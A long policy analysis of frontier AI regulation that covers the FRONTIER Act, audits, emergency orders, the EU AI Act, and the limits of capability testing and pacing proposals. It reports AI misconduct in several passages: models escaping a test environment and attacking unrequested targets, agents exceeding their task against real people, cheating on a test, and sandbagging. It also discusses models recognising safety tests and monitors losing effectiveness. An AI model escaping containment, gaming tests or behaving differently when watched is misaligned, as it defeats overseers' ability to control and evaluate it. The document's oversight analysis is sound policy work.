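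The FRONTIER Act also sets a standard for acceptable precautions: a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model should bring $2 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes. Many people would accept that for a loss society can recover from. But if the loss were an irreversible loss of control, the same test would let an optimistic forecast of benefits justify almost any risk, unless officials put an enormous value on the loss. A fixed ceiling on risk would avoid this problem, but the risk would be just as hard to measure.

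### Outside testing

Outside evaluators can check whether a company follows its own framework or whether the framework is any good. If a company's framework promises one test a year for biological weapons risks and the company runs one, it passes the first check even if the test is useless.

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, adds an independent audit to rules much like California's. It requires auditors to be competent and to follow accepted standards, but the developer pays them, and the Act does not expressly let the state write more detailed rules. Bullock expects auditors to compete for developers' business by giving them the least trouble. He thinks the Act's text is well designed and that the problem is Illinois's limited capacity to run a technical programme for companies based elsewhere.

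The FRONTIER Act would require both checks. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks. The very largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire an organization licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their precautions were adequate. That organization would report at least every six months to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not negotiate over the findings before the government saw them. The company would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any problems, and the organization would have seven more days to say whether the plan was adequate.

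An evaluator could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. But the bill would protect it from nearly all lawsuits, so people harmed by a bad evaluation could rarely recover anything from the evaluator.

Bullock complained that the June draft did not clearly say what would happen if an evaluator found a company's precautions inadequate. The July bill only partly fixes this. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. For lesser faults, later regulations would set when corrections are compulsory. The bill's list of punishable violations includes failing to reply to the evaluator but does not clearly include ignoring the evaluator's advice.

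Members of Congress also disagree about who should do the testing. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days in advance, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. Government testers have security clearances and don't have to please customers, but the government must compete for staff with AI companies, which can pay far more. All these schemes depend on tests being able to detect the danger.

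### A duty of care

Under a *duty of care*, the law requires a company to take reasonable precautions but lets it choose them. If somebody suffers harm and sues, a court decides whether the company did enough. The company does not need permission and may not have to submit anything until the lawsuit starts.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a federal version in September 2026. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that it would require companies to design their products "with the goal of" preventing catastrophic risks. A few days later, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) added that the Secretary of Commerce might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions. That power would improve on ordinary liability, because an official could use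 it before anyone was hurt.

American courts do not have to accept a company's defence that its rivals did no better. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A judge could likewise decide that every frontier developer should have been running a test that none of them ran, but the developers would learn this only after an accident.

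Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a separate House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Easier lawsuits give companies more reason to prevent harms they can pay for, but little more reason to prevent damage that would exceed their assets.

### The power to refuse or stop a model

The Senate draft would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. No text was public by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill before the November election.

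The FRONTIER Act shows much more clearly how such a power might work. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend its development, its release or the company's own use of it. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not copy the model's abilities into a new one.

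The procedure begins with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the government must show that the evidence supports the order. Except in constitutional challenges, no court can intervene until the Secretary issues a final order, so a company might wait about six weeks for a judge to review the case. A final order lasts 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it repeatedly by making a new finding each time. In principle, renewals could keep a model off the market for years without any statute forbidding models of that kind.

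The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so the disaster itself need not be close. The Secretary could probably justify stopping a model on these terms, but the bill never requires the Secretary to act, even when a licensed evaluator reports the danger. Bullock points out that Howard Lutnick, who was Secretary when the draft appeared, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

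Anthropic's framework lets legislators choose the agency's powers. In its main option, the agency could fine a company, forbid it to deploy more models until it corrected a violation, or restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests that legislators could require the agency to go to court first, or could let it act on danger only if the company's risk assessment or the outside evaluator had already found a significant risk. The second safeguard would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but it would also keep the agency from acting on a risk that its own scientists had found and both the company and the evaluator had missed.

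Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the framework to the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The comparison slightly overstates how strict the framework is. A new type of airliner may not carry passengers until the agency certifies it, whereas under Anthropic's main option and the FRONTIER Act a company may go ahead unless the government stops it. An understaffed regulator would therefore delay a new airliner but not the sale of a new model.

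The federal government has already blocked public access to a model without a law designed for that purpose. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, its newest model at the time. Anthropic had no practical way to separate foreign users from others, so the order amounted to withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime, with no due process for the company. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might still avoid that procedure by giving a different reason, such as trade policy.

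### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains prohibitions, but it regulates frontier development without forbidding it. Article 5 makes it illegal to put AI systems on the market, put them into service or use them for certain practices. The ban on live facial recognition by police in public places covers only use and has exceptions. Article 5 doesn't ban any training method or level of capability.

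Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts most research. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also exempts systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. The drafters wanted to protect scientific freedom, and university laboratories are the obvious beneficiaries, but a company that built a system solely to automate its own AI research could argue that it qualified too.

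Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have duties once the models reach the market. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses *systemic risk*, meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It does not need a licence. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and it can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

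In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 at the earliest. They also agreed to ban AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Like the other bans in Article 5, this one covers a particular harmful use. Neither change relaxed the duties on frontier models.

### Harm before release

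In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan cited the escape in a release supporting the FRONTIER Act, which she and Obernolte introduced that week. Days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most advanced models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown.

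The incident happened during a test, so a rule that takes effect only at product launch could not have prevented it. A reporting rule might not have covered it either. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and Anthropic's framework uses the same condition. Both also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. A company could therefore argue that an escape that injured nobody was not reportable. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was injured, but it does not define "loss of control".

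A developer can be liable for harm its model causes even if it has not released the model. If the model breaks into another company's servers, that company can sue for the damage. But victims can sue only if they know about the harm. If a model secretly sabotages its developer's safety research or helps build a more dangerous successor, people outside the developer might not find out.

Some laws already reach inside the company, at least to ask for information.

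| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Duties for internal use | Power to stop internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | The safety framework must cover it; risk summary to the state every three months | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar to California's | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Passed | Similar to California's, with an outside audit | None |
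| EU AI Act | In force | Developers of marketed models must also assess risks from development | None for purely internal models |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | In committee | Risk summary every three months; evaluators examine internal use at the largest developers | Emergency order |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | Risk report every six months covers substantially riskier internal models | Unclear |

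According to the preamble of the EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A bank that trained a large model to sort its own files would be exempt. If an AI company uses an unreleased model to write the training code for its next product, the exemption depends on whether that work is "essential" to the product, and no court has settled this.

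Quarterly reports are also slow. A company could use a new model internally for six weeks and then release it, all between two reports. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that developers report on the automation of their AI research every quarter and whenever it changes materially. In September, the group and others asked Senate leaders in a letter for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". California's SB 27 and Amodei's November outline would go further and make a company wait before using a new model in its own research.

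Regulation can therefore cover internal deployment without becoming a ban, but legislators have to tie the duty to training or use instead of release. A duty that starts when training finishes would have applied to most frontier models weeks before their public release. Addressing dangerous abilities that appear during training would require an earlier duty, such as testing at set points in a long training run. The rules would not cover new training methods until someone used them in a model large enough to be regulated.

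### The case for stopping at regulation

Supporters of regulation without prohibitions argue that it keeps more of the benefits of AI. A company that can show its model is safe can sell it, and an order under the FRONTIER Act can restrict a single use, such as access to a biology tool, and leave the rest of the model available. Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if companies make them badly. Representative George Whitesides, who helped found a new House caucus on AI safety, told reporters that the choice between doing nothing and banning AI was "a false choice" (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026).

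Another argument is that regulators can learn as they go. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew which risks would appear first or how to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws first. By June 2026 he thought the evidence justified compulsory testing and a power to block models. He considered regulation enough for the time being, but accepted that governments might need stronger measures if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

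The gradual approach works only if the rules can get tighter as well as looser. The FRONTIER Act falls short here because it would let officials raise the compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but not lower it. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below the threshold, and only Congress could bring it back under the bill. Anthropic proposes an annual review of which developers the rules cover, and suggests adding a threshold based on capability if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

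Supporters also expect regulation to drive less research abroad or into secrecy than prohibitions would. This is convincing for disclosure and testing requirements, which cost a large developer little compared with a training run and let the government see how fast the technology is advancing. It is less convincing for strict licensing, because a developer who expects to be refused a license has a motive to hide its research or move it abroad, just as it would under a prohibition.

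These arguments make a good case for regulation wherever a regulator can recognize a dangerous model in time to stop it. They do not address the view that no available test could show a superintelligence to be safe. A regulator who held that view would refuse every application for a superintelligence, but a later official could change that policy without asking the legislature.

### Who writes the rules

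Other critics of regulation say that the largest companies write the rules to suit themselves. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when an agency or legislature comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky who leaves office in January, made this charge after Amodei announced that he would campaign for AI laws. According to Newsweek, Massie said that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and pay for politicians' campaigns, and that he did not think Congress would ever "bite the hand that feeds it".

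Some evidence supports this. Frontier developers were publishing safety frameworks before any American state required them, and the laws that passed mostly made that practice compulsory. Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals. OpenAI published its own plan for federal regulation eight days before Anthropic did. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment. It also notes that most of what the plan needs to work does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

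A large company can also gain from rules that it can follow more easily than its competitors can. An audit that costs $5 million a year takes 0.025% of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion, but a quarter of revenue from one that earns $20 million. The best reply to this objection is that the high thresholds in these proposals exempt small competitors. The thresholds do less to protect a developer that has just crossed them and faces the same audit as companies ten times its size.

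Anthropic's framework also contains provisions that a company trying to protect itself would probably have left out. Anthropic opposes replacing state laws unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures. It says that obeying federal rules should not shield a company from lawsuits under state law, and it suggests assigning evaluators at random so that companies cannot shop for a lenient one. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the Great American AI Act, so the industry did not simply get the bill it wanted in Congress.

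Companies know the most about how their models work and fail, so they can also argue that they have to be involved. Their knowledge is a reason for legislators to question them closely, but it does not explain why a developer should choose its own evaluator or set its own limit for acceptable risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told the Senate that the government should set binding standards and that independent auditors should check compliance. The group's own proposal would let developers choose some of their auditors, but the government would assign others and do the main examination itself.

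Regulators need companies' cooperation every six months, so a government that relies on regulators has to pay for enough expertise of its own to notice when a company's account of its models is wrong. Companies would lobby over the wording of a ban too, but once it was in force, its enforcers would not need this regular cooperation.

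## Whether tests can show that a model is dangerous

A licensing body has to decide whether a model is safe enough to approve, and a court enforcing a ban on a capability has to decide whether a model has that capability. Both would normally rely on tests.

Rules based on compute or activity mostly avoid the need for such tests, but they separate dangerous models from safe ones less precisely. A compute threshold could block a huge model that only forecasts the weather and allow a small one that designs viruses.

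### From a score to a ruling

Suppose a law forbids models that can do AI research without human help. Testers choose 50 research problems that each took human specialists several days, and a model solves 30 of them. The legal threshold is 25, so the court rules that the model can do AI research.

The evidence does not fully support that ruling. The score covers 50 particular problems, while the law forbids a general ability. Testers prefer problems whose answers a computer can check, and much real research has no such answers. The score also depends on how much time, money and software the testers give the model. It might solve 35 problems with more resources, or only 20 with fewer.

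A test produces a *false alarm* when a harmless model scores above the threshold, and a *miss* when a dangerous one scores below it. False alarms can happen because a model saw similar problems during training, or because it cheats. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report describes a cyber test that was impossible to solve because of a setup error. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. If such an attempt succeeds, the model gets a high score without the skill the testers meant to measure, although the cheating may itself be a warning. AISI uses an automated monitor to catch cheating, but expects it to overlook some cases.

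Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms. If tests were as accurate as the licensing body in the hundred-project example, they would flag 4.5 dangerous projects and 9.5 harmless ones on average, so about two-thirds of the flagged projects would be harmless. A licensing body might accept that, because a refused company can improve its evidence and apply again, but a criminal court could not convict people on the basis of such a test.

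The same doubtful test result can therefore count against a developer that has to show its model is safe, but in the developer's favour under a criminal ban, where a prosecutor has to show that the model has a forbidden ability. The FRONTIER Act is closer to a criminal ban in this respect, since the government would have to justify an emergency order with evidence.

### What a clean result leaves open

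A model that fails every task may still have the ability. If it fails all *n* tasks, the highest success rate that is still plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 50 tasks in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 6%. At that rate, anyone who could make 50 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The limit also assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of the dangerous ones and that the testers elicited the model's full abilities. Users often find better ways to work with a model months after its release, and anyone who has a copy can train it further.

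Tests can also be too easy. In June 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tried to set a quick upper limit on what the model could do by testing it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR could not set the limit without writing harder tasks. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. On this evidence, a licensing body that required proof of an upper limit would have had to refuse Mythos 5, and a prosecutor could not have proved that it could automate research.

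Harder tasks are expensive to write, and models can soon complete them. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had *saturated*, meaning they could no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR summarizes a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

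A legislature might write a time horizon into a law. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 27 hours could then correspond to anything from 12 to 62. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress, which hardly matters for forecasting but could decide whether a company had committed a crime under a ban.

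Officials may sometimes have no test to use. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents went beyond their assigned task and took action against real people, in an incident reported in August. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. If a law had required those tests before release, officials would have had to delay new models for weeks or approve them untested.

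### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Capability tests measure what a model can do, but it is harder to establish whether the model would do harm of its own accord. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), one of the most detailed cases any developer has published on this point, argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. Anthropic says its models probably lack the strong covert capabilities that would let them do harm unnoticed. It expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about, and considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that appears across most situations. It also argues that its safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger. Even so, it rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

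In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

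Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

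If Anthropic's methods could easily have missed severe misalignment, its failure to find any is weak evidence that there is none. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and the company's search would find half of such faults and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance is still about 5%. If the search could find 95% of such faults, the chance would fall to about 0.6%.

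The judgement about limited capability is more solid, but it will not last as models get stronger. An official who approved the July models because they were too weak to cause a catastrophe would have to judge a much stronger model on the evidence about misalignment, which METR found inadequate.

### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an *alignment evaluation*, a test of whether it will behave as its developers intend. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them.

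In the worst case for testers, a model would behave well whenever it suspected a test, much as drivers keep to the speed limit when they suspect a police car is behind them. Its behaviour in those tests would reveal little about how it usually behaves. Suppose a model behaves well in all 100 scenarios of a test but considers the possibility of a test in 96 of them. If all 100 scenarios count, the formula above gives a highest plausible rate of misbehaviour of about 3%. If only the other four count, the rate is about 53%, which is too high to be reassuring.

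However, a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently, and AISI's figure describes what the model did inside tests. If the model were just as suspicious during ordinary work, it would have less reason to behave worse there. To learn whether suspicion affects the model's behaviour, officials would need to compare how it behaves in tests and in real use, but they have no data from real use when they decide whether to let a new model go ahead.

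This is a bigger problem for rules about behaviour than for rules about ability. A model can hide a bad tendency by behaving well, but to hide an ability it has to fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. AISI found in 2025 that models could sometimes do this when prompted, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Models have improved a great deal since, so that finding is only limited reassurance. Still, if a model hacks into a computer during a test, that is good evidence that it can hack, even if it suspected it was being tested. Such evidence can be used to enforce a ban on abilities, like the one in S.5493. A red line based on a model's propensities, as the scientists at the Shanghai meeting proposed, would depend much more on tests that are less reliable when the model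 suspects it is being tested.

Developers can supplement tests by monitoring models while they work. OpenAI does this during training and internal use, and also uses AI agents to look for misbehaviour. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Monitoring also produces evidence only once somebody is using the model, so it is more useful for deciding whether to withdraw a licence than for deciding whether to allow the first use.

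### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

To assess automated research, an evaluator can look at the laboratory's progress as well as the model's test scores. METR staff did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

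The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how quickly scores had risen since October 2025 with how quickly they rose from March 2024 to October 2025. The main estimate is that they now rise 1.9 times as fast.

| Measure | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
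| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. According to Mowshowitz, including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so an official who tested only public models would have seen less acceleration.

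METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

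Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

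### Could the figure prove a crime?

S.5493 bans systems that can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research but puts no number on "greatly". If a court took it to mean at least a doubling, METR's main estimate of 1.9 times would fall just short, with a confidence interval extending well to either side. If a 50% increase were enough, the main analysis would just about support the charge, but some of the alternative analyses would not. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the uncertainty METR reports would be enough to create reasonable doubt.

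The court would also have to decide what the model must accelerate. METR's figure describes progress in capabilities, but the bill refers to the process of research, which might mean how fast researchers work. Cotra argues that researchers must have sped up much more than progress has. Progress comes partly from more training compute, so for AI to double it, better methods would have to arrive roughly two to three times as fast. Finding methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

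speed of finding methods = √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, a two- to threefold increase in that speed requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because new ideas become harder to find, though she calls this very uncertain. The same evidence might therefore show a doubling of speed or a tenfold increase in labour, and most juries would consider a tenfold increase enough to count as "greatly".

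Anthropic employees have informally reported a twelvefold boost from internal models, but a defence lawyer could easily challenge that number. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the sample size and question framing, among other things, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

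Causation would be disputed too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and research compute to the power of 0.45, so if both increased fourfold, labour would speed up progress by a factor of about 2.1 and compute by about 1.9. Allowing for extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. A prosecutor could reply that the company bought the extra compute because AI had made compute more useful, so AI caused some of that effect too.

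Even if AI caused all of it, the prosecutor would have to isolate the effect of one system. A company could measure that effect in a controlled trial by giving one model to half its research teams, chosen at random, and comparing their results with the other half's after three months. But its lawyers would probably advise against the trial because the results might prove a crime.

Before an expert could present any of this to a jury in federal court, the judge would have to find the expert's method reliable. Judges often consider a method's error rate and whether other specialists accept it. METR publishes its uncertainty, which helps, but outsiders can't check conclusions that depend on redacted evidence. Prosecutors could subpoena that evidence, and the judge could keep it from the public. The defendant would still be entitled to challenge it, and could cite METR's remark about several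 plausible interpretations.

The defence might also question METR's independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a real check, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Those ties would barely weaken METR's testimony against Anthropic, since people with friends at the company have no obvious reason to exaggerate its offences. They matter more when a licensing body relies on METR for assurance that a model is safe.

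A prosecutor would probably do better to rely on the word "automate" and the company's own records. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". Internal logs could show which model did which work, and a court could read them without a capability index, although it would still have to decide what "automate" means. METR's estimate would be more useful earlier in the case, as a reason for officials to demand those logs.

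## Pauses, waiting periods and the conditions for lifting a ban

Several proposals restrict frontier research for a limited time or to a limited degree. The main designs are a *pause*, which stops a type of work until some condition holds; a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one; and a cap on the share of compute that goes to research. These designs depend less on capability tests than permanent bans or licences do, because an official can count days or chips without knowing what a model can do.

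| Design | Fixed in advance | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Which work stops | Whether the condition for restarting holds |
| Waiting period | The number of days and the forbidden use | Whether a model is new enough to start the clock, and which tasks count as capability research |
| Research compute cap | The percentage | What counts as research, and how to measure compute |

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest using such measures in sequence. The first would be a stopgap pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. The second would be either minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research (perhaps 70% and 25%), or a rule that companies may do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Finally, outside assessors would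 apply a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed just below that ceiling for a year would run a risk of about 11%. The ceiling would also bring back the problem of measuring risk, since nobody can tell a monthly risk of 1% from one of 3%.

### Amodei's five principles

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about misalignment. He had since changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment. By "pacing"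 he meant giving that work time to keep up, without halting training.

His November essay turns this into an outline for legislation. The first three of its five principles are stricter versions of what Anthropic proposed in June. Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally, instead of every six months. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with about the same access as an employee. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares this arrangement to bank supervision.

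The fourth principle, the speed limit, is the only one that includes a number. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei points out that AI-assisted research ranges from filtering training data, which companies have done with AI for years, to models building their own successors through a process no human understands. With a waiting period, legislators don't have to define where in that range recursive self-improvement begins.

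A waiting period would still require deciding which models trigger it. A company that made ten small updates instead of one big one could argue that none was significantly more capable than the last.

The fifth principle would in effect pause the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds until safety and security had improved to match. The thresholds would be fixed, but an official would have to judge whether the safeguards had kept up. METR found the evidence on that point in Anthropic's risk report inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers a cap on research compute for now. He supports giving the government the power to block models, even though he expects disputed judgements, because he trusts the companies less than the government to weigh the risks in the public interest.

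### Anthropic's 14 days and its delayed training run

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Parekh notes that safety and security work is exempt and that Amodei describes the wait as an experiment. The company may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

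Anthropic's promise depends on the purpose of the research, while Amodei's proposed law seems to depend on its effect. If an engineer asked a new model for a better way to monitor training, and the answer also made training cheaper, Anthropic would have kept its promise, but the law might require it to set the discovery aside until the waiting period ended.

Anthropic also moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" when American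 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The six-week delay may set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks, because its researchers keep working in the meantime. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, a run that starts six weeks late gets about 13% more out of the same chips. Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate.

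### How much a waiting period slows things down

Suppose that each generation of models takes 120 days to build and that a company can do nothing useful towards the next one during the wait. Then

generations per year = 365 ÷ (120 + days of waiting)

A year holds 3.0 generations with no wait, 2.7 with a 14-day wait and 1.9 with a 75-day wait, the midpoint of Amodei's range.

In practice, the company would keep working with its previous model during the wait. If that model is 80% as productive as the new one, the company loses only 15 days of work over a 75-day wait. It would then complete 2.7 generations a year, the same as if it stopped work entirely for a 14-day wait.

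| Wait | 120-day generations, no overlap | 120-day generations, old model 80% as productive | 30-day generations, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 12.2 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
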